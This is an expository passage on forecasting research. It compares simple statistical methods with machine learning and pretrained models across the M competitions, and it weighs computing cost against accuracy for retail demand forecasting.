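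## Simple and elaborate methods in the forecasting competitions

The Cdiscount study compared simple forecasters only with one another. Forecasting competitions compare them with elaborate methods, usually with each method run by someone who knows it well, and score the forecasts on data the organisers held back. The most influential are the M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. In the first three, between 1982 and 2000, simple methods did at least as well as complex ones. In M4 (2018), the top two entries combined simple forecasters with machine learning, and in M5 (2020), machine-learning models won outright.

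### M1 and an hour per series

In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon found that simple methods forecast 111 series better than ARIMA models did. One person had run all the methods, so critics could blame that person for the result. For *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (1982), Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues therefore had experts run the methods they knew. The competition, now called M1, covered 24 methods and 1,001 series, of which 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. The organisers chose the series by quota, not at random, to cover firms, industries, national economies and populations. The experts forecast 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months ahead.

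The Box–Jenkins method, in which an analyst studies graphs of each series before choosing an ARIMA model, took more than an hour per series. Bayesian forecasting took about five minutes to set up, and nearly all the other methods ran automatically. Because of the time involved, the organisers let three participants forecast a sample of only 111 series. These three used Box–Jenkins, Lewandowski's FORSYS and a method by the statistician Emanuel Parzen.

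The main conclusions of M1, according to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* page, were that complex methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, that the ranking of methods changed with the error measure, and that combinations were more accurate on average than the methods they combined. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) recall that simple models beat ARIMA in the 1979 study, M1 and M2.

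Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, calculate that in M1 the naive method and SES, both applied after seasonal adjustment, had an average percentage error 34 percent below that of 16 more complex methods. This calculation uses the results for all 1,001 series, which leave out Box–Jenkins and the two other methods that ran on only 111. A few very inaccurate methods can also raise the average error of the 16, and Holt's method did poorly in M1 partly because of its starting values. Compared with Bayesian forecasting alone, SES had an advantage of 12 percent.

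M1 also tested only methods that extrapolate a series from its own past. Armstrong and Lusk (1983) explain in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* that the organisers had no data on possible causes, such as prices or advertising. M2, which ran from 1987 to 1989, partly filled this gap. Its five participants forecast 29 series in real time and could adjust their forecasts using company information and their knowledge of the economy. The adjustments did not make the forecasts more accurate, and combining was again the best approach. M2 is much weaker evidence than M1 because it had so few series and forecasters.

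### M3 and the Theta method

M3 (2000) tripled the number of series to 3,003. The International Institute of Forecasters lists 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 other series. The 24 methods tested included neural networks, expert systems and commercial programs that choose a method for each series. The new Theta method, whose forecasts are equivalent to SES plus half the fitted trend, had the lowest average error.

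| Method | Average sMAPE |
|---|---|
| Theta | 13.01% |
| ForecastPro (commercial) | 13.19% |
| ForecastX (commercial) | 13.49% |
| Automatic Box–Jenkins | 14.01% |
| SES | 14.32% |
| Naive2 | 15.47% |

Theta's error was 7 percent below that of the automatic Box–Jenkins method and 9 percent below that of SES. Its lead over the commercial programs was small, and ForecastX was marginally ahead of it on ordinary percentage error. SES did slightly worse than Box–Jenkins, so M3 is stronger evidence for simple methods that allow for a trend than for SES.

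An equal-weight average of two standard methods, automatically chosen ETS and ARIMA models, later nearly matched Theta on the M3 series. The average had an error of 12.77 percent, compared with 12.76 percent for Theta in the same recalculation. Alone, the ETS models had an error of 13.07 percent and the ARIMA models 13.57 percent.

The neural network in M3 was 3.4 percent less accurate than the damped trend. In 2011, Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos reported the results of a separate competition for neural networks. Entrants submitted 27 methods, 22 of them neural networks, for up to 111 monthly series. The organisers added six simple methods, including SES, Holt's method, the damped trend and the average of the three. Green and Armstrong calculated that the simple methods' errors were 9.9 percent smaller than the neural networks'. The typical network did 4 percent worse than the naive forecast.

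### Ninety-seven comparisons

Green and Armstrong included these competitions in a review of all the evidence they could find on simple and complex forecasting. They call a forecasting process simple if the people who use the forecasts can understand the method, how the model represents earlier knowledge, how the parts of the model relate to each other, and how the model and its forecasts relate to the decision. The number of variables and the effort of building the model don't matter. A combination of a hundred forecasts can therefore be simple if its users can understand it in these ways.

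One review covered 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods from 32 papers. In 81 of them (84 percent), the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about equally accurate. In the 25 papers that gave enough figures to measure the difference, complex methods had errors 27 percent larger on average.

| Type of method | Comparisons | Simple better or similar | Extra error from complexity |
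|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 4 | 4 | 28.2% |
| Extrapolation | 62 | 51 | 27.5% |
| Causal models | 23 | 19 | 25.3% |
| Combinations | 8 | 7 | 23.9% |

Green and Armstrong call their assessments crude because the original studies defined simplicity in different ways, and they do not claim that the review is complete or the estimate definitive. They looked especially for cases where complexity helped, wrote to the researchers they cited and asked for contrary evidence over more than two years. But they decided themselves which methods were simple, and they counted a draw in favour of simplicity.

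Selection is a larger problem, because the review mainly concerns simple methods that earlier experiments had already validated, while the complex methods had passed no such screening. Green and Armstrong observe that only statisticians' imaginations limit the number of complex methods. A shortlist of proven methods will usually beat the average of an unscreened list, whether or not complexity itself does harm. In M3, for example, they compared the average error of three simple methods, which did not include Theta, with that of 17 complex ones, and the gap was less than 1 percent.

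Averages also don't show how well a complex method can perform when used skillfully. If a typical neural network loses to the naive forecast, many entrants probably chose poor settings or had too little training data. A poor average is a good reason to distrust an untested network, but a forecaster who has tested several networks on held-out data can't use it to judge how well the best one will perform.

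Poor tuning can make simple methods less accurate too, as bad starting values did with Holt's method in M1. Green and Armstrong believe that many of their 97 comparisons did not use the best simple methods available, and that a fairer test would have favoured simplicity even more.

### M4: combinations lead, pure machine learning fails

M4 covered 100,000 series from six fields, at six frequencies from hourly to yearly. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 50 of the 248 participants completed forecasts for all the series. Seventeen entries scored at least as well as Comb, the equal-weight average of SES, Holt's method and the damped trend. Twelve of these were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The best 16 entries had an average sMAPE about 4.5 percent below Comb's.

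| Entry | OWA | Improvement on Comb |
|---|---|---|
| Smyl's hybrid | 0.821 | 8.6% |
| FFORMA | 0.838 | 6.7% |
| Median of four statistical methods | 0.848 | 5.6% |
| Comb | 0.898 | |
| Naive2 | 1.000 | |

The third row shows how accurate forecasts could be without training across series. Petropoulos and Svetunkov ran automatic ETS and ARIMA models, a version of Theta and another smoothing model on each series, then took the median of the four forecasts. The median improved on Comb by about two thirds as much as the winner did.

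Makridakis and colleagues report that none of the six entries that used only machine learning beat Comb, and only one beat Naive2. Five years of monthly data contain only 60 observations, far too few to set the weights reliably in a network that has a few hundred of them. The two leading entries avoided this problem by training on thousands of series at once, and they used simple forecasters for part of the task.

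### How Smyl's hybrid works

The winner was Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber. His method uses exponential smoothing to remove each series' level and seasonality, and a neural network to predict what remains. For a series with one seasonal pattern, the method has four steps.

First, smoothing equations like those of the multiplicative Holt–Winters method, but without a trend, estimate the level and a factor for each season:

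$$\ell_t = \alpha\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1} \qquad\qquad s_{t+m} = \gamma\frac{y_t}{\ell_t}+(1-\gamma)\,s_t$$

Second, the method takes a window of recent observations, divides each one by its seasonal factor and by the current level, and takes logarithms. A product that sells 20 units a month and one that sells 20,000 then look alike if they have grown at the same rate, so one network can learn from both.

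Third, a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one window to the next, turns each window into a number $g_h$ for each horizon *h*. These numbers replace Holt's straight-line trend and can represent growth that speeds up, flattens out or reverses.

Finally, the method restores the level and the seasonality:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t\, s_{t+h}\, e^{g_h}$$

For the toy shop with an adjusted level of 200 and a January factor of 0.8, an output of zero gives a forecast of 160, the same as Naive2's. An output of 0.02 raises the forecast by 2 percent, to 163.

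Each series has its own α, γ and starting seasonal factors, while all the series in a training group share the network's weights. Training fits all of these together, adjusting them after each batch of forecasts to reduce the error. The loss is close to absolute error but penalizes forecasts that are too high slightly more, because Smyl's early versions tended to forecast too high.

The final forecast is an average over several networks. For the monthly and quarterly series, Smyl trained a group of networks at the same time and repeatedly assigned each series to the ones that forecast it best. The networks came to specialise in different kinds of series, which made their errors less alike.

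The M4 results do not show how much each part of Smyl's method contributed. The failure of the pure machine-learning entries suggests that the smoothing step mattered, but those entries also differed from Smyl's in design, tuning and how they used the other series.

### How FFORMA learns its weights

FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging), by Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and Talagala, came second. It averages forecasts from standard methods and uses machine learning only to choose the weights. The methods include the naive forecast, a random walk with drift, Theta, automatic ETS and ARIMA models, and a small neural network.

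To train it, the researchers withheld the last part of each series, as long as the competition's test period. They ran every method in the pool on the rest and recorded its error on the withheld part. They also described each series by 42 features, such as its length, the strength of its trend and seasonality, and how closely each value resembles the one before.

Boosted trees then learn to turn the features into a score $z_k$ for each method, and the scores become convex weights:

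$$w_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This is the same formula as exponential weighting, with a predicted score in place of past losses. If the pool consisted of SES, Holt's method and the damped trend, scores of 0, 1 and 1.5 would give weights of 0.122, 0.331 and 0.547, the same as total losses of 6, 4 and 3 gave with η = 0.5. Unlike online aggregation, which needs past errors on the series being forecast, FFORMA can weight the methods for a series it has never forecast before, because it relies on how they did on similar series.

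The trees are trained to make the weighted average of the methods' errors as small as possible:

$$\sum_{\text{series}}\sum_k w_k L_k$$

Here $L_k$ is the error of method *k* on the held-out part of the series. Suppose three methods have errors of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Equal weights give an average of 1.00, and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 lower it to 0.94. The formula leaves out the gain from errors of opposite sign cancelling. Minimising it perfectly would put all the weight on the method with the lowest expected error. In practice, the limits on the trees' training keep the weights spread out, and cancellation then makes the combined forecast better than the formula implies.

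FFORMA beat the median of the four statistical methods by only about 1 percent in OWA, though the two combined different pools of methods. Weights learned from 100,000 series did a little better than a fixed rule. A retailer with a few hundred short series would have much less data to learn them from.

### M5: daily sales at Walmart

Brundage (2019), in *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, welcomed M4 but noted that it differed from forecasting problems he had met in practice. Other commentators asked for related series and data on outside influences, and M5 provided both. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes daily unit sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores across three US states, from January 2011 to June 2016. Teams also received prices, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the days when each state's stores accepted food-assistance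 benefits.

The task was to forecast sales over the next 28 days for all 30,490 combinations of product and store. Adding these up gave forecasts for departments, categories, stores, states and total sales, 42,840 series in all. The competition ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and attracted 5,507 teams.

Many products sell nothing on most days, so absolute error would have rewarded forecasts near zero. The organisers scored each series with a squared version of MASE instead:

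$$\text{RMSSE} = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{naive}}}$$

The numerator is the method's error over the 28 test days, and the denominator is the root mean squared error of the naive method's one-day-ahead forecasts over the training period.

The organizers of the M5 competition gave each of the 12 levels of aggregation the same weight in the score, and weighted the series within each level by recent sales in dollars. The three levels for single products contain 42,686 of the series but count for only a quarter of the score. The other nine levels contain 154 series and count for three quarters, and total sales alone count for a twelfth.

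The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks automatically chose an exponential smoothing model for each product in each store and added up the forecasts. It used no prices, no calendar and no information from other products. Only 415 teams, or 7.5 percent, beat it, and fewer than half beat the naive forecast. Some teams may have done poorly because they lost interest after a first attempt. Another 257 teams made a submission that would have beaten the exponential smoothing benchmark but chose a different one as their final entry.

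The winner's error was 22.4 percent below the benchmark's. Five teams improved on the benchmark by more than 20 percent, 42 by more than 15 percent and 106 by more than 10 percent. The table gives the weighted errors at some of the levels.

| Level | Seasonal naive | SES | Best benchmark | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 0.560 | 0.921 | 0.426 | 0.199 |
| Store | 0.718 | 0.944 | 0.580 | 0.400 |
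| Department in a store | 0.888 | 0.994 | 0.728 | 0.573 |
| Product, all stores | 1.223 | 1.071 | 1.012 | 0.966 |
| Product in a store | 1.176 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Average of all 12 levels | 0.847 | 0.969 | 0.671 | 0.520 |

The winner's error on total sales was less than half the benchmark's. For a single product in a single store, it was only 3 percent lower, and even simple exponential smoothing (SES) came within about 5 percent. Sales at that level are mostly noise, while the weekly pattern and holiday effects are clear in the totals. SES does badly on the totals because it ignores the day of the week.

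Specialised methods for slow-selling products did little better than SES. Croston's method separately smooths the size of each sale and the time between sales, then divides the first by the second. A product that sells three units every five days gets a forecast of 0.6 units a day. Croston's method had an average score of 0.957, about 1 percent better than that of SES.

When the organisers applied exponential smoothing and ARIMA to single products, exponential smoothing scored 0.671 and ARIMA 0.908. Their equal-weight average scored 0.723, worse than exponential smoothing alone, yet it had the best mean rank of all 24 benchmarks across the individual series. The results differ because the weighted score depends heavily on a few large totals, where ARIMA did badly.

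### How the winners forecast

YeonJun Im, a student at a South Korean university, won with LightGBM, a fast program for building boosted trees. Im trained separate models for each store, each category in a store and each department in a store, in two versions. One version forecasts a day at a time and treats each forecast as actual sales when forecasting later days. The other doesn't use its earlier forecasts as inputs, so early errors don't compound. Of the resulting 220 models, six applied to each product in a store, and the final forecast was the equal-weight average of those six.

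The second-placed entry averaged five LightGBM forecasts that used prices and the calendar but no past sales. It then scaled them to match the trends that a neural network had forecast for the larger totals. The third took an equal-weight average of 43 neural networks. So the three best entries all weighted their ensemble members equally, but those members were complex models.

### What other series and outside data added

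Training one model on many series lets it learn from events that are rare in any single history. Five years of one product's sales include only a handful of Super Bowls, but a model trained on thousands of products has thousands of examples of sales around each one. Every top-50 entry that the organisers could examine was trained across series, and all five winners used prices, the calendar or both.

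Because the winners did both at once, their scores cannot separate the two advantages. Some pairs of benchmarks changed less at a time.

| Change to the benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, with events and benefit days added | 0.720 | 0.679 |
| ARIMA, with events and benefit days added | 0.796 | 0.691 |
| Neural network, trained on all products instead of one | 0.977 | 0.961 |
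| Random forest, trained on all products instead of one | 1.010 | 1.065 |

Outside data lowered the error by 6 percent for exponential smoothing and 13 percent for ARIMA. Both models forecast total sales and then divided the result among the products. For exponential smoothing, the error fell by 25.5 percent on total sales but did not improve for individual products within a store. Even with the outside data, exponential smoothing was slightly less accurate than the best benchmark, which forecast each product separately without outside data.

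Learning across series helped the neural network by less than 2 percent and made the random forest worse. This is a weak test, because both models used only the last 14 days of sales, with no prices or calendar, and trained on just three short windows from each series. The organisers think that cross-learning and the trees' ability to capture non-linear effects probably account for much of the winners' remaining advantage, but they ran no experiment to confirm this. All four machine-learning benchmarks in the table did worse than a forecast that repeats last week's sales, which shows how much depends on the details of a method.

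### How far the M5 result extends

The final ranking is based on a single 28-day period. Later tests of the leading approaches on other periods of the same data gave inconsistent results, so the exact order of the winners was partly luck. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, adds that contests encourage risky forecasts, since a risky forecast may win a prize and a team loses nothing by finishing 50th instead of 20th. He does not think luck explains the repeated success of boosted trees. Winners of two earlier Kaggle contests, on grocery sales and restaurant visits, also used LightGBM.

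Kolassa reports that the winner beat the exponential smoothing benchmark on 58.5 percent of the individual series, and that the benchmark beat all five prize-winners on 19.3 percent. The prize-winners had concentrated on what the score rewarded. When the organisers ranked the top 50 entries by their average position across all series, the winner came 13th and the runner-up 47th.

Walmart's sales data may also have suited simple methods unusually well. The company keeps prices low all year and runs few promotions, whereas many retailers depend on them. Kolassa expects elaborate methods to have a clearer advantage where promotions cause large jumps in sales, because exponential smoothing cannot account for a discount in advance. Boosted trees outperformed SES at Cdiscount in a season of heavy promotions, which is consistent with this view.

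The sixth M competition, in 2022 and 2023, moved to finance. Teams predicted how 100 shares and funds would rank by their returns, and most did worse than a benchmark that gave every asset the same chance of finishing in each fifth of the ranking. This result resembles the earlier success of the naive forecast on share prices, although the competition did not compare smoothing with machine learning.

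The M5 organisers argue that small gains in accuracy can considerably reduce stock. Kolassa replies that the studies they cite concern monthly drug sales and aircraft parts, not supermarket shelves. Suppose a shop with no stock will sell three units next week. A forecast of four is more accurate than a forecast of six, but if the product comes in cartons of eight, the shop orders one carton either way. Of 929 products at a European retailer he worked with, only 18 percent could be ordered singly, and the most common carton held 12.

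## Smaller sets of models and the cost of computing

A retailer that forecasts millions of series pays for the computing to fit every model. A simple method is good enough if the accuracy gained from more computing wouldn't be worth the cost. Even automatic exponential smoothing, the best benchmark in M5, takes a lot of computing, because the software fits every candidate ETS model to a series before choosing one. In *Wielding Occam's razor*, Petropoulos and colleagues tested how many of those candidates are worth fitting.

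### Eight models instead of nineteen

The study used 50,045 monthly series from the M1, M3 and M4 competitions, about 96 percent of them from M4, and withheld the last 18 months of each. For each pool of models, the software fitted every model in it to the earlier data and chose the one with the lowest AICc, a version of AIC that penalizes extra parameters more heavily when the series is short.

The largest pool contained the 19 ETS models that are not prone to estimation problems. Three other pools each applied one restriction: no multiplicative trends, no undamped trends, or no models that pair multiplicative errors with additive seasonality. The "reduced" pool applied all three, which left eight models:

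| Components | Additive errors | Multiplicative errors |
|---|---|---|
| Level only | ANN | MNN |
| Damped trend | AAdN | MAdN |
| Seasonality | ANA | MNM |
| Damped trend and seasonality | AAdA | MAdM |

SES (ANN) is in the reduced pool, but Holt's method (AAN) is not.

The researchers also scored the 95 percent prediction intervals, the ranges that should contain the actual value 95 percent of the time. An interval's score, where lower is better, is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the actual value falls outside it, scaled in the same way as MASE. Before scaling, an interval from 90 to 130 scores 40 if sales are 120, and 240 if sales are 135.

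| Pool | Models | MASE | Interval score | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All usable models | 19 | 1.046 | 2,374.9 | 1.268 |
| No multiplicative trends | 15 | 0.947 | 8.3 | 0.797 |
| Only damped trends | 12 | 0.979 | 14.9 | 0.898 |
| Matched errors and seasonality | 16 | 1.047 | 2,374.9 | 1.023 |
| Reduced | 8 | 0.942 | 8.2 | 0.365 |

The reduced pool had a 10 percent lower MASE than the full pool and took 71 percent less time. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from removing multiplicative trends, which sometimes produced explosive forecasts. The software, a package for the statistics language R, has left those trends out by default since 2015, so the 15-model pool is a fairer baseline. Compared with that pool, the reduced one had seven fewer models and took 54 percent less time, but its MASE was only 0.5 percent lower.

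To check whether their choice of eight was just lucky, the researchers scored all 337,365 possible pools with at least one model from each row of the first table. The reduced pool ranked in the top 1 percent. However, the choice was not entirely blind, because results from M4 had already shown that the damped trend beats Holt's method on most of the same data.

The study selected one model per series and did not test averages. Averaging point forecasts from the same eight models would take about as long, because selection also requires fitting all of them. Akaike weights could then be calculated from the AICc values with almost no extra computation.

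### Larger searches for ARIMA models

For ARIMA, the researchers varied the maximum order, which is the total number of past changes and past errors a model may use, including seasonal ones. They tried eight limits and fitted every model that each one allowed. The table shows six of the eight limits.

| Maximum order | Models | MASE | Interval score | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.962 | 9.0 | 0.03 |
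| 2 | 15 | 0.938 | 8.7 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 35 | 0.933 | 8.7 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.931 | 8.8 | 4.28 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.932 | 8.8 | 16.07 |
| 8 | 495 | 0.941 | 9.1 | 255.35 |

Raising the limit from two to four made the search 30 times slower and lowered MASE by 0.007. Raising it from four to eight made the search another 60 times slower and the forecasts worse. Standard software avoids much of this work by moving step by step from one promising model to the next.

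With a limit of two, ARIMA was faster and slightly more accurate than the reduced ETS pool. Its intervals were worse, which is a disadvantage for a shop deciding how much spare stock to hold.

### Machine learning on monthly and retail data

On the same monthly series, a single LightGBM model trained across all the data had a MASE of 0.921, 2.2 percent below that of the reduced ETS pool. It took 7.7 seconds per series, 21 times as long as the pool. That time includes a search over 240 combinations of settings, and a firm that kept the same settings from month to month would need much less time.

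Petropoulos and colleagues then compared the methods on Walmart's daily sales from M5. They used the 28,298 product-and-store series with more than two years of data and refitted every method for each of 13 consecutive 28-day test periods. The LightGBM ensemble closely followed the M5 winner's design. It had 110 models and used three of them to forecast each series. Many sales figures are zero, which ruled out multiplicative models and left six models in the full ETS pool and four in the reduced pool.

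| Method | RMSSE | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM ensemble | 0.717 | 0.710 |
| ETS, six models | 0.713 | 0.603 |
| ETS, four models | 0.714 | 0.416 |

Exponential smoothing was slightly more accurate here, although the M5 winner had beaten it by about 3 percent on single products. The new test is more representative because it covered a full year instead of 28 days and gave every series equal weight. But the researchers simplified the winner's method by leaving out the models that build on their own earlier forecasts, and the inputs they list do not include prices. They also tested only single products in single stores, so the result doesn't cover forecasts for whole stores or departments.

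### Coarser searches and less frequent refitting

A forecaster can also save time when fitting a single model. Nikolopoulos and Petropoulos (2018), in *Forecasting for big data*, compared a full search for the SES parameter with a faster, less exact one. The two searches did not differ significantly in average accuracy, which agrees with the earlier calculation from Muth's model. A grid from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 needs nine passes through the data, while a grid from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 needs 99.

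Petropoulos (2025), in *How can we cut the carbon costs of computing*, estimates that using less exact parameters saves 50 to 90 percent of computing time. He also recommends choosing models and parameters less often, and reports that this reduces accuracy by less than it reduces the computing load. Petropoulos and Spiliotis (2025), in *The Trade-offs Between Forecasting Performance and Computational Cost*, also report large time savings without a significant loss of accuracy. However, refitting α for each forecast did help on the telecommunications series that Gardner cites.

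The Cdiscount ensemble needs no parameter search because its 73 members have fixed settings. Updating the forecasters and their weights takes perhaps 2,000 arithmetic operations per new observation. At a billion operations per second, one processor core could update 10 million series in about 20 seconds, not counting the time to read and store the data. An ensemble of many fixed forecasters can therefore require far less computation than one carefully fitted model.

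### Ten million forecasts a day

Consider a retailer with 500 stores that each sell 20,000 products, which makes 10 million series. It forecasts all of them daily and rents computing at $0.05 per core-hour, the price Petropoulos and colleagues assume. With the times from the Walmart test, fitting the four ETS models takes

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.416}{3{,}600} \approx 1{,}156 \text{ core-hours}$$

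and costs $58.

| Method | Core-hours per fit | Cost per fit | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS, four models, refitted every 28 days | 1,156 | $58 | $750 |
| ETS, four models, refitted daily | 1,156 | $58 | $21,100 |
| ETS, six models, refitted daily | 1,675 | $84 | $30,600 |
| LightGBM ensemble, retrained daily | 1,972 | $99 | $36,000 |

The first row leaves out the tiny cost of updating the level, trend and seasonal terms between refits. Retraining LightGBM less often would also save money, but it would still have to run its trees for every new forecast.

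Running time can matter more than the money spent on computing. On 100 cores, the four ETS models take about 12 hours and the LightGBM ensemble takes about 20. At the speed measured on monthly data, an ARIMA search up to order four would take five days, which is too long for a daily forecast.

### Savings for Walmart, in dollars and trees

Petropoulos and colleagues made the same calculation for Walmart, assuming 5,000 stores with 200,000 products each, or a billion series. Replacing the LightGBM ensemble with the four ETS models would save about $210,600 a year with weekly forecasts and $1.48 million with daily ones. Compared with the six ETS models, the four would save $135,200 and $949,000. These figures assume that Walmart would refit every model for every forecast.

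To estimate emissions, they reran the monthly experiment on a Google cloud server. Using the reduced ETS pool instead of all 19 models saved 0.371 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent over the 50,045 series. They then scaled this up to 40 billion online series, which is 1 percent of all combinations of 100 million products and 40,000 postal areas. With daily forecasts, the reduced pool would save 108,286 tonnes a year, as much as 3.2 million trees absorb.

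That figure is probably far too high for retail data. The smaller pool saved 0.90 seconds per series in the monthly experiment, partly by removing the slow multiplicative trends, but only 0.19 seconds in the Walmart test. If emissions are proportional to computing time, the annual saving falls to about 22,000 tonnes for the online series and 560 tonnes for the billion store series. Petropoulos mentions the 3.2 million trees right after a saving of more than $1 million for a retail chain, but the tree figure assumes 40 times as many forecasts as the store calculation.

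### When a small gain in accuracy pays

The $1.48 million is only 0.15 cents per series per year, so a very small benefit would justify the extra computing. Suppose forecast errors cost a retailer $2 a year for each product in each store, through unsold stock and missed sales. A method that reduces this cost by 0.1 percent saves 0.2 cents, which is more than the 0.15 cents spent on computing.

Staff can cost much more than computing. If the more complex method needs one additional specialist at $150,000 a year, the retailer with 10 million series pays another 1.5 cents per series, and the method has to reduce the cost of errors by about 0.8 percent to break even. For a retailer with 100,000 series, the same salary adds $1.50 per series, and the method would need to eliminate three quarters of the cost of errors.

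A lower forecast error does not necessarily reduce these costs. Kourentzes (2019), in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, points out that the effect of an error depends on the stock in hand. Suppose a shop reorders a product only if it expects to have fewer than two units left at the end of the week. With 20 units in stock, it places no order whether the forecast is five or nine. With ten units, it places no order if the forecast is five, but it reorders if the forecast is nine, because it expects to have only one unit left. A more accurate forecast has value only in the second situation, and Kolassa's example of cartons shows that even then the size of the order may not change.

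Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2018) noted that researchers knew little about how useful different forecasting methods were for managing stock. A retailer can compare two methods by recalculating past orders with each method's forecasts and counting the orders that differ. If almost none do, the method that needs less computing is enough.

### What pretrained models cost to run

The comparisons with LightGBM include the time to train it. Pretrained forecasting models are large neural networks that have already learned from many other series, so they need no training on the retailer's own data. Their computing time comes from running the network for every forecast.

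*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) measured computing times on 54 energy series. The table gives median times on a server with graphics processors (GPUs) for models that also used weather and calendar data.

| Model | Training per series | One forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | None | 0.47 seconds |
| TiRex-2 (pretrained) | None | 0.69 seconds |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 8.1 minutes | 1.13 seconds |
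| Random forest | 37.9 minutes | 1.13 seconds |

Training one XGBoost model took as long as about 1,000 forecasts from Chronos-2. This contradicts the usual assumption that a larger model needs more computing time, at least when the alternative is a separate machine-learning model for each series. The researchers used 250 trials to tune the tree models, so the gap would be smaller with less tuning. A model trained across thousands of series, like the LightGBM ensemble, also needs much less training time per series.

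Exponential smoothing was not part of that comparison, but it takes less computing time on ordinary processors. Obermeier and colleagues also ran Chronos-2 without a GPU, where a forecast took a median of 1.4 seconds on eight cores, or 11 core-seconds. That is about 27 times the 0.416 seconds it took to fit the four ETS models to a Walmart series. The computers, data and forecast horizons differed, so this ratio is only a rough guide.

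GPUs narrow the cost gap between pretrained models and ETS. *The Complexity Router* (Soni, Guduguntla and Das, 2026) reports a speed of 3.5 forecasts per second for the pretrained model TimesFM 2.5 on a single GPU. At that speed, 10 million forecasts take about 794 GPU-hours, compared with 1,156 core-hours for the four ETS models. TimesFM would be cheaper only if a GPU-hour cost less than about 1.5 times as much as a core-hour.

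But the speed may have been measured by forecasting one series at a time, and GPUs work much faster on large batches. At 100 forecasts per second, the job would take 28 GPU-hours. It would then cost less than refitting the ETS models daily if a GPU-hour cost less than about $2, but less than refitting them every 28 days only if a GPU-hour cost less than about 7 cents.

A forecaster can also use the pretrained model only for series likely to benefit from it. Soni and colleagues used four features of each series, including the strength of its trend and seasonality, to choose between a pretrained model and a small linear one. On daily M4 series, their rule used the pretrained model for 32 percent of the series and had a MASE of 1.179, compared with 1.206 for the pretrained model alone and 1.233 for the linear model alone.

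Calculating the features took about as long as seven forecasts from the linear model, so the rule saved money only if a pretrained forecast cost at least 11 times as much as a linear one. If the four ETS models replaced the linear model, the 0.9 milliseconds needed for the features would be negligible. The rule would then save money whenever the pretrained model cost even slightly more to run than the ETS models, but it would need retuning and testing for that pair.

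## Simple methods against pretrained forecasting models

A pretrained model is worth the extra computation only if it forecasts better than simpler methods, and in tests from 2026 that depended on the data. On monthly business series, Google's TimesFM-3 beat Comb by about 5 percent but only tied with an average of three stronger automatic methods. Pretrained models that used weather forecasts were clearly ahead on energy data. On US housing inventory, an older version of TimesFM did worse than a damped trend.

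### How a pretrained model forecasts a new series

A forecaster has to choose or fit α for each series before using SES. A pretrained model, often with hundreds of millions of parameters, keeps the same parameters for every series and uses the history only as input. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a family of models with 102 million and 256 million parameters.

The model first puts the series on a common scale, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the history:

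$$z_t = \operatorname{arcsinh}\left(\frac{y_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The arcsinh function is almost a straight line near zero and grows only logarithmically for large values, which limits the effect of outliers. For sales of 10, 12, 13 and 16 units, μ is 12.75, σ is 2.17 and the latest value, 16, becomes 1.20.

Next, the model cuts the history into patches of 32 consecutive values and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, combines the patches using weights that depend on their contents. SES also weights past observations, but only by their age. Finally, the network outputs several quantiles for each future period and reverses the scaling. If the scaled median for next month is 1.4, the forecast is 12.75 + 2.17 × sinh(1.4), or 16.9 units.

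Design choices made before training affect every later forecast. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared two Amazon models, Chronos and Chronos-Bolt, and varied the patch size. Larger patches favoured slow movements over fast ones. On a signal that mixed the two, Chronos-Bolt with patches of 16 values largely missed the fast part. Training on squared or quantile errors pulls forecasts towards the mean or median of the possible outcomes. The original Chronos, which forecasts by choosing among discrete values, shows less of this pull.

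### Benchmarks that overlap with the training data

A fair test excludes any values used to build the model. This is hard to guarantee for pretrained models, because their developers train them on large public collections and the usual benchmarks come from similar sources. In 2025, Marcel Meyer and others examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory report in *Foundation or Formula* (2026) that only about 6 percent of these datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. An overlap of 0.1 percent could change the mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

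A model can benefit from overlap between its training data and a benchmark even if it never received the test values. The original Chronos was trained on the monthly M4 series without the competition's test period. It was still trained on thousands of closely related series, an advantage it would not have on a new retailer's data.

Weak baselines can also make pretrained models look better than they are. *Foundation or Formula* repeats the criticism that many evaluations use poorly tuned single methods instead of the combinations that do well in forecasting competitions. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (2025) uses a stronger baseline, an equal-weight average of automatic ETS and ARIMA models, a version of Theta and a variant of exponential smoothing.

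### Nine artificial processes

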